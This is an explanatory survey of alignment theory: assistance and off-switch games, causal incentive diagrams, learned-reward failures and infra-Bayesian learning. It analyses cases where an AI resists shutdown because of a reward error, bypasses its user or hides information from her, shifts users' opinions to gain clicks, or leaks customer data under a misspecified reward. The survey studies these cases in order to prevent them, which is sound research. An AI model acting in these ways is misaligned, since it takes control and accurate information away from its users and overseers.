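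MIRI calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. People could correct it about the colour, but none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that they object to paperclips.

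Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50, so it takes the risky job whatever she recommends. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points, more than can be gained in all the other cases. Letting the human order a shutdown does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to comply, because carrying on scores higher under its faulty reward function. If the designers hard-code obedience to the order, she can recommend the safe job and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. The loss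 returns if the robot can reach the risky job without passing the point where she could stop it.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI that has learned people's true preferences needs no correction, and that one whose prior excludes those preferences would go wrong under any method of learning values. Critics accept both points but want shutdown as a safeguard for the second case. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether designers can write a prior broad enough to include what people want, which is the realizability assumption applied to values. Nobody has shown how to write such a prior, and the off-switch theorem gives no protection against a badly designed one.

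Some researchers no longer rely on the agent's uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the assigned task last. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. Someone still has to define deference correctly in the first proposal and choose suitable rewards in the second.

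A robot's confidence can cause trouble even when it is well short of certainty. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes, A or B, out of blocks. At one point, A requires the next block to go at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. If the robot assumes that the human is simply building, a block at the side is twice as likely under A as under B. A robot that gave A a probability of b before seeing the human place a block at the side now gives it 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half if b was below one third. So if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it builds B whatever the human does.

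Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. They prove that, in a restricted class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. Earlier critics worried that such a robot would misread people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds more to what people do, whether or not they are trying to teach it, and that this gives people more control over the result.

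### When each side sees only part of the world

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI has obtained some code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

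| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user must decide from the version alone. She refuses on 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agrees on 2.0, where it is +2. The average payoff over the whole game is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do best if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore has the AI bypass the user on legacy code, even though she is perfectly rational and it wants exactly what she wants.

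An AI can always defer without loss if the human's information already includes everything relevant that the AI has observed. When each has relevant information the other lacks, Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often in optimal play. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference, although it never lowers their best joint payoff. Designers who want an AI to defer may have to accept a lower payoff, because changing what each side knows does not reliably produce deference.

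A helpful AI may also have a reason to hide things. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who has asked for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can tell her only by removing versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Someone who saw only that entries were missing would say that the AI had withheld information, but a user who knows the AI's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies for the human and the AI always avoids interference, if interference means giving less information to a human who knows the AI's policy. In practice, users rarely know an AI's policy in such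 detail.

Human error gives the AI another reason to interfere. A user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when the options seem closer in value. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0, picks correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. With the manual, she often errs when the difference is only 1 and averages 3.86, so the AI shows her the summary.

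In a simulated choice among five products, the AI gained nothing from hiding information when it had no private knowledge, but it had more reason to hide it as its private knowledge grew. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, which in effect made the choice for her. So an AI that underestimates people could take decisions away from them while still being a perfect assistant according to its own model.

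### Solving assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve only toy versions of these games because the number of joint policies grows exponentially. With ten possible preferences and five actions on each side, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for games that repeat over T rounds. They guarantee a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would obtain, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round tends to zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most experts believe they are different.

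The theorem assumes that the human's preferences are not affected by what happens in the game. It also assumes that the human follows a specified learning algorithm, which real users will not do. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how hard these games are than about how an assistant would perform with people.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant with people. They built a game based on Minecraft in which a player builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were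 wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Separate parts of its network predict the finished house and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan.

To train the AssistanceZero assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues built a model of the human player from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working alone, this simulated player took 245 building actions and completed 90% of the house. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179 actions and completed 93%, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert, as in the first stage of training many chatbots, saved the simulated player only about four actions. In a study with real players, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for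 a human expert. When a player broke a misplaced block, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed similar ones.

These results count against the old objection that assistance games are intractable. They do not test the safety argument, because the assistant had no off switch and its prior came from the same collection of houses as the test goals. Laidlaw and colleagues propose to train language models in the same way, with a second model playing the user and a third judging whether the assistant completed the user's hidden task.

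### Reading incentives off a graph

Solving a game requires exact numbers, which designers seldom have. The Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration of researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, studies what designers can conclude from the causal structure alone. Its members include Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey, who described the sign error above. The group's main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph with one kind of node for decisions, another for the agent's utility, and a third for everything else. An arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides. Every other arrow means that the first node influences the second.

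Take a system that chooses posts for a social network and gets its utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and her opinions influence what she clicks:

posts → later opinions → clicks

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, defines an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if changing how its decision affects that variable, while keeping the decision's other effects the same, would change its utility. They prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The posts example has such a path, so the system may have a reason to shift people's opinions towards whatever gets more clicks.

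The designers can remove the path by estimating the user's opinions before the system acts and rewarding the system for the clicks that this estimate predicts. The system's posts may still change her opinions as a side effect, but no path leads from her later opinions to its utility, so it has nothing to gain from changing them.

The criterion is more useful for ruling out incentives than for establishing them. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without a path, but a path shows only that some choice would create it, and the numbers in the real system may be different. The graph also doesn't show the direction of the incentive. In the off-switch game, the same path runs from the robot's decision through the state of the switch to the robot's utility, whether the robot has an incentive to keep the switch working or to disable it.

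Researchers have also used causal models to study shutdown. According to Garber and colleagues, Carey and Everitt (2023) define several forms of human control, including obedience, and find conditions under which four algorithms guarantee some of them. All such analyses assume that the designers have drawn the causal graph correctly and that the trained system pursues the utility in it, but a neural network that learned to get clicks in training may be pursuing something else.

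### Why capable agents need world models

A causal influence diagram represents the designers' knowledge of the world, and the agent itself may have no causal model. Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent must have learned such a model if it copes with enough changes in its environment.

The proof works by inferring the agent's beliefs from the point at which its decision changes. Suppose an AI decides each day whether to close a mountain road. Closing it loses 1 unit of utility and an avalanche on an open road loses 5, so the best policy is to close the road when the chance of an avalanche is above 0.2. Engineers then announce that they will prevent avalanches on a random fraction q of days, without saying which. If the chance of an avalanche was p, it is now (1 − q)p. If an ideal agent stops closing the road once q passes 0.5, p must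 be 0.4, since (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. By repeating this with changes to other variables, an observer can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility.

The theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision, that this decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility, and that the agent knows which change has occurred. It also assumes that the best action differs between some of the changes. The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose error is proportional to the agent's regret when that regret is small.

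Richens, Abel and colleagues extend the argument to agents that act over many steps in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). They assume a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent observes fully and in which it can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to pursue any goal in a large family of goals with up to n stages, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. To learn how often an action leads to a certain result, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: to get that result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals, divided by n, is close to the true probability p. The error in the recovered estimate is at most

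√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. Such recovery is provably impossible for agents that can reliably achieve only one-stage goals.

Both theorems weaken the hope that developers could build a very general agent that knows little about how the world works. They also suggest that people could extract such an agent's world model and check it. But the proofs recover the model from the agent's choices and don't show how to find it in a network's weights. The proofs also assume that the agent is competent across a huge range of changes or goals, which nobody has established for any existing system.

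### When a learned reward is accurate but unsafe

World models don't specify what an agent values, and developers usually have to learn a reward function from data. Theoretical reward learning is the study of when this can succeed. One obstacle is that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this ambiguity and the errors that arise from incorrect assumptions about how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, which are present in most applications. Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

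A reward model that is nearly correct on its data can still produce a terrible policy. Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's logged replies are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.9, and the other 0.1% disclose another customer's data, with a true reward of 0. A learned reward model rates the ordinary replies correctly but gives the disclosures a reward of 1. Its average error on the logs is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A chatbot that maximises the learned reward will disclose data in every reply, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

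Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove the general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If every action in every situation has some probability of appearing in the data, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. In the chatbot example, a model that ranks disclosures at least as high as ordinary replies must have an average error of at least 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so any smaller error would guarantee a good policy. If disclosures made up one reply in a million, the error would have to be below 0.0000009. Developers who do not know how rare the worst actions are in their data cannot tell what error is low enough.

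Developers often penalise a model for moving far from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. With the standard penalty, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference chatbot discloses data in 0.1% of replies, training with λ = 0.1 raises this to only 0.27%, but training with λ = 0.01 raises it to 96%. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures can still occur with such penalties.

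## The learning-theoretic agenda: agents whose world is larger than their hypotheses

Assistance games protect people only if the machine's prior over rewards includes what people want. Theorems about how an agent learns the rest of its world usually rely on a similar assumption, called realizability, that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the whole environment. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to build a theory of learning whose guarantees hold even without such a hypothesis. Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, describes the work in both roles as the same.

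*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why learning theory might matter for alignment. It considers a universe shared by several agents, some of them AIs that try to act in the interests of groups of users. Each agent has only partial information about the universe and about what the others do and want. An AI has to learn what its users want while it learns everything else, so a proof that it will serve them has to be partly a proof about learning. CORAL, a small organisation attempting such proofs, spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher. Vinayak Pathak now also publishes under CORAL's name.

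### What a Bayesian learner cannot guarantee

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. As Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that an agent with such a prior will eventually predict its observations almost correctly if it keeps to one policy. Without a grain of truth, the agent's predictions may never improve.

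In Gelb's example, an agent watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, this probability settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. The agent does worse if the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, and for the first 11 of them the agent still thinks heads more likely. In the run of 64 heads that follows, it favours tails for the first 21 flips. More data never fixes this, because the runs keep getting longer.

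The problem is harder to avoid when the world contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members. Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open despite recent progress.

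An opponent can also exploit a Bayesian's assumptions. In a thought experiment Gelb describes, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half. Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse, and he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average and accepts. But Omega knows both answers and can predict what Bob would say. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His average result is therefore 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

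One reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the real obstacle, since an agent can sometimes identify a function that it could never compute. For example, one function might give the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and another the size of the largest group in which none are linked. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own test can tell them apart with a single network of n points, all linked to each other, for which the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

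Learning theory's standard response to unrealizable problems is the agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak object that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside simple settings. In reinforcement learning, they usually require an unmanageable amount of data.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

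Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a hypothesis specify less. A hypothesis can be a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members, instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

Suppose a ticket costs 0.5 and pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Its expected gain from buying is between −0.1 and 0.2. The worst case, −0.1, is less than the 0 it gets from declining, so it declines. A Bayesian who believes the chance is 0.55 expects to gain 0.05 and buys. The infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't sell the ticket for 0.5 either, because it would lose 0.2 on average if the chance of heads were 0.7. It buys only at a price below 0.4 and sells only at a price above 0.7.

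The same rule protects a bettor from Omega. Her credal set contains every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the true answers. For any bets she might place, some distribution in the set makes her lose on average. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. Economists knew this decision rule long before CORAL, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989. The agenda adds a theory of how an agent can learn which set is right.

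Sets are useful for learning because they let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting how a car will move. Physics and the car's design limit how fast it can accelerate, but the learner may not want to assume anything about the driver. A hypothesis can list the positions the car could reach without assigning probabilities to the driver's choices.

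The agent can still place ordinary probabilities on the hypotheses themselves. If it gives probability one half to the range from 0.4 to 0.7 and one half to the range from 0.6 to 0.7, the ticket is worth 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. Evidence for the narrower range would lead it to buy the ticket.

Updating is less straightforward. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, and then looked at the worst case, could abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent runs a market stall, and the sky is sunny or cloudy with equal probability. On cloudy mornings it can stock umbrellas. Its credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures:

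| | Profit on a sunny day | Profit from umbrellas on a cloudy day |
|---|---|---|
| Wet season | 0 | +1 |
| Dry season | +4 | −1 |

Before the agent sees the sky, the plan to stock umbrellas on cloudy days is worth 0.5 in a wet season and 1.5 in a dry one, so its worst case is 0.5. Stocking none is worth 0 and 2, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore plans to stock umbrellas. If the morning is cloudy and the agent now considers only cloudy days, the worst case for umbrellas is −1, and it drops the plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

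The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping account of the sunny day that did not occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set the rule out for finite problems. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. The agent values a payoff f at

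λ·E[f] + b,

where E is the expectation under μ. When it makes an observation, it deletes the branches that the observation rules out and adds their expected payoff to b. On the cloudy morning b is therefore 0 for the wet season and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the dry one. Umbrellas are then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 or 0.5 × (−1) + 2 = 1.5, exactly as before, and the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the values without changing their order. If the set has only one member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

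### Regret when nature can choose

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) examines how fast such an agent can learn. In each round the agent takes an action, sees an outcome and calculates its reward, a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. In each round, Nature may pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the agent's action, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done. The setup therefore doesn't assume that people or markets behave the same way from one day to the next.

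Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the most reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. Suppose the true hypothesis allows one slot machine to pay out with any chance above 0.4 and another with any chance above 0.3. The benchmark is then 0.4 a round, even if nature gives the second machine a high chance of paying out. Researchers who study adversarial problems more often compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, but in some multi-step problems, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

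The learner in this paper has to balance earning reward against finding out which hypotheses are false. It makes predictions using a betting market, an idea that comes partly from MIRI's logical induction. Every hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds can't keep straying from the true hypothesis, because its bettor would then keep making money until it had more than the total wealth.

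Accuracy in this sense is not enough. If the true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8 and the market predicts 0.9, then the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

For robust linear bandits, in which linear constraints link the hypothesis to the distributions it allows, they prove a regret bound that grows as √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The bound is also proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's 2024 bound was proportional to its square. For reinforcement learning with few states and actions, the best earlier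 bound grew as T^(2/3) over T episodes, while the new one grows as √T. At a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when T is large.

These theorems limit how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. Kosoy and Pathak study the computation needed for linear problems in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the average outcomes it has reason to consider possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner overlooks many bad possibilities and overrates its options. It plays the option that looks best, and when the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include that outcome. Each stretch multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so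 the number of stretches is at most logarithmic. Between stretches, the learner gets roughly the reward it expected.

A simple version plays the same option for a fixed block of T^(2/3) rounds before checking, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). A better version, which runs in polynomial time, stops playing the option as soon as the outcomes have deviated far enough, and this reduces the regret to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the first bound mostly themselves, then gave their notes to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T.

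They also prove that the efficient case depends on the shapes of the outcome and action sets. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, which makes an efficient algorithm very unlikely. This is an ordinary case, since probabilities over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the actions can form an arbitrary polytope. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They show with another example that learning can be hard even when this planning is easy.

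### Predictions that admit several answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* removes rewards and probabilities and keeps only the sets. On each round, the learner sees a situation and predicts a set of labels. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the label that appears is missing from its set, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. For example, suppose the learner is predicting the next character in a Python file. After "2=" at the start of the file, only another "=" is legal, so including any other character is an underconfidence mistake. After "2==", both "3" and "x" are legal, but "#" is not.

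In the classical theory, a learner's worst-case number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows at a steady rate. Kosoy proves that with sets there is exactly one more possibility, in which the number grows roughly as √N over N rounds.

One of the paper's examples, recast as a form with many fields, shows where the square root comes from. Exactly one field is compulsory, and people may fill in the others or leave them blank. On each round the learner sees one field and predicts either "filled" or "filled or blank". It can start with "filled or blank" for every field and switch to "filled" once people have filled in that field √N times without ever leaving it blank. It then makes at most √N underconfidence mistakes on the compulsory field before switching. It can make an overconfidence mistake only once per field, and only after √N earlier rounds on that field, so it makes at most √N of those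 too. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 200 mistakes in total.

Kosoy still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. This is a weaker assumption than usual, because the hypotheses can leave much of the world unspecified, but she does not analyse what happens when it fails. She reports that her first attempts suggest the classical methods do not carry over.

### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tested it on problems small enough to check by hand. Four of these were ordinary two-armed bandits, each a pair of slot machines with fixed chances of paying out. On these four, the learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses, as it should.

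They then gave it two machines whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. An agent that sticks to the second machine loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the better choice, while one that sticks to the first can lose 0.5. The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

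The agent also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But it started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test involves a trap. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two worlds instead of assigning a probability to each. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and with Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random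 according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
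| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage over Bayesian agents that are badly wrong about the risk, but none over a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it does far worse than either Bayesian agent. Its median regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse machine 99 times, at 0.4 each time, so it hardly ever chooses the better machine, even though that machine is almost always harmless. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe is and how far the designers trust their estimate of its probability. The agent can handle only finite lists of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and decisions without lasting consequences.

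### From learning to alignment

A low-regret learner pursues whatever reward its designers give it, so the theory so far does not make an AI pursue what its users want. Kosoy's approach to this problem uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, which changes what the agent's hypotheses are about. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts its own observations and values its own rewards. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a physicalist agent as one that does not regard itself as inherently special. Such an agent views the universe from outside and has to work out where in it, if anywhere, its own program is running.

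Kosoy and Appel proposed the theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Each hypothesis jointly describes the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A construction called the bridge transform then determines, roughly speaking, which computations the physical universe carries out. For example, a calculator working out 7 × 8 carries out the computation because its display depends on the product, whereas a sign with "56" painted on it would look the same whatever the product was. The construction requires credal sets, because with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses it degenerates and more or less every program counts as running all the time.

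The original theory restricted what such an agent could want. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent could never prefer that the universe not run an additional computation. People do have such preferences, and most would rather that a mind in agony did not exist. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this restriction the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that drop the requirement.

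Physicalist Superimitation is the alignment protocol that Kosoy builds on this theory. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes it as a hypothesised way for an AI to reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It was earlier called PreDCA, for its steps of precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI would look for agents among the computations that the universe runs and pick out its precursors, the agents without which it would not have come to exist. It would then identify its user among them, infer the utility function that best explains the user's behaviour, and pursue it.

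In an assistance game, the designers tell the machine which player is the human. Here the machine has to identify the human in the physical world, which should make it harder for someone to mislead it by tampering with its inputs. But the inference has to work even when people act against their own interests, and a mistake about who the user is would be disastrous. In her review, Kosoy considered this the most promising direction she knew of. It is still a proposal, with no proof that it works and no runnable algorithm.

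Orthogonal, an organisation founded by Tamsin Leake, proposed a different way to specify a goal mathematically. Leake's *Orthogonal* explains that the organisation largely shared MIRI's view of the risks and meant to produce the needed research while others restrained their AI systems to allow time for it. In its proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a researcher receives a file containing a question and, after a fixed interval such as a week, saves a file containing an answer. The formal goal refers to the answer that the researcher would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. By passing notes from one such imaginary week to the next, the researcher could in effect think for centuries before writing down a utility function for the AI to maximise.

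Both schemes need a mathematical way to locate something in a physical universe, a file for QACI and a person for Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation. Physicalist Superimitation then infers values from what the user is already like, so it depends on a correct theory of how behaviour reveals preferences. QACI instead has the researcher work out the values by deliberating, so it depends on the researcher's reasoning staying sound over a long chain of imaginary weeks.

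The agenda has many more open problems than people working on them. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it underrated and suggests that the automated alignment researchers many people now hope for might work on the problems Kosoy has set out. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to the √T bound is a modest example, on a problem that the human authors had already stated precisely and half solved.

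### Pessimism, cost and neural networks

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that prepares for the worst must also take advantage of a friendly world if it has low regret on every hypothesis in its class. This answers the worry, which the trap experiment seems to confirm, that such an agent would do nothing useful. In the ticket example, suppose the agent's class contains a hypothesis for each possible lower limit on the chance of heads, such as "at least 0.4", "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.6". If the true chance is steady at 0.6, all three are true. Low regret against "at least 0.6" means earning close to 0.1 a round, so the agent has to learn to buy. The slot-machine agent never changed its mind because it had only one hypothesis, with wide ranges, and so had nothing to learn.

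This answers the objection only where exploring risks little. The regret theorems apply when the loss in a single round is limited and an action's guaranteed value stays the same throughout. If a mistake can be permanent, an agent may be unable to find out that the world is favourable without risking an irreversible loss, and no learner can guarantee low regret in all such worlds. Kosoy hopes to deal with these traps through an unfinished theory of metacognitive agents, which reason about their own reasoning.

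Results on computational efficiency are mixed. The polynomial-time learner shows that robust learning can be efficient in at least one case, but the hardness results cover cases very close to that one, and Appel and Kosoy's broader bounds come with no efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak conclude that any other efficient class will need special structure, but leave open what that structure is.

The theory's distance from neural networks is a more serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to use it soon. Its learners work with an explicit class of hypotheses, while the developers of a language model have only weights and a loss. Kosoy plans to address this with a theory of compositional learning, which would explain how an algorithm can learn much faster by exploiting the way regularities in the world are built from simpler ones. Kosoy thinks it may explain why deep learning generalises as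 it does, or else lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. If it explains deep learning, developers could apply the guarantees to systems like those they already train. If it only leads to new algorithms, those would have to match neural networks in performance before many developers would switch, and so far CORAL's learners handle bandits and small tables of states.

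## Natural latents and condensation: when two minds share concepts

Under Kosoy's protocol, an AI would study its user to work out what she values. John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell, would rather express the goal in concepts that the AI already has. In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research aims, he proposes to learn how minds represent concepts, search a trained AI for a concept that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's planning towards it. A hospital could use this approach to have an AI keep its patients healthy only if something inside the AI corresponded to what the staff mean by "healthy".

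Two minds can make equally accurate predictions without sharing concepts. An astronomer who puts the Sun at the centre and one who puts the Earth there can predict the same positions in the sky, but only the first one's model has to include the distance from Mars to the Sun. Likewise, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that a network could write exactly as people do and still have concepts that can't be faithfully translated into human ones.

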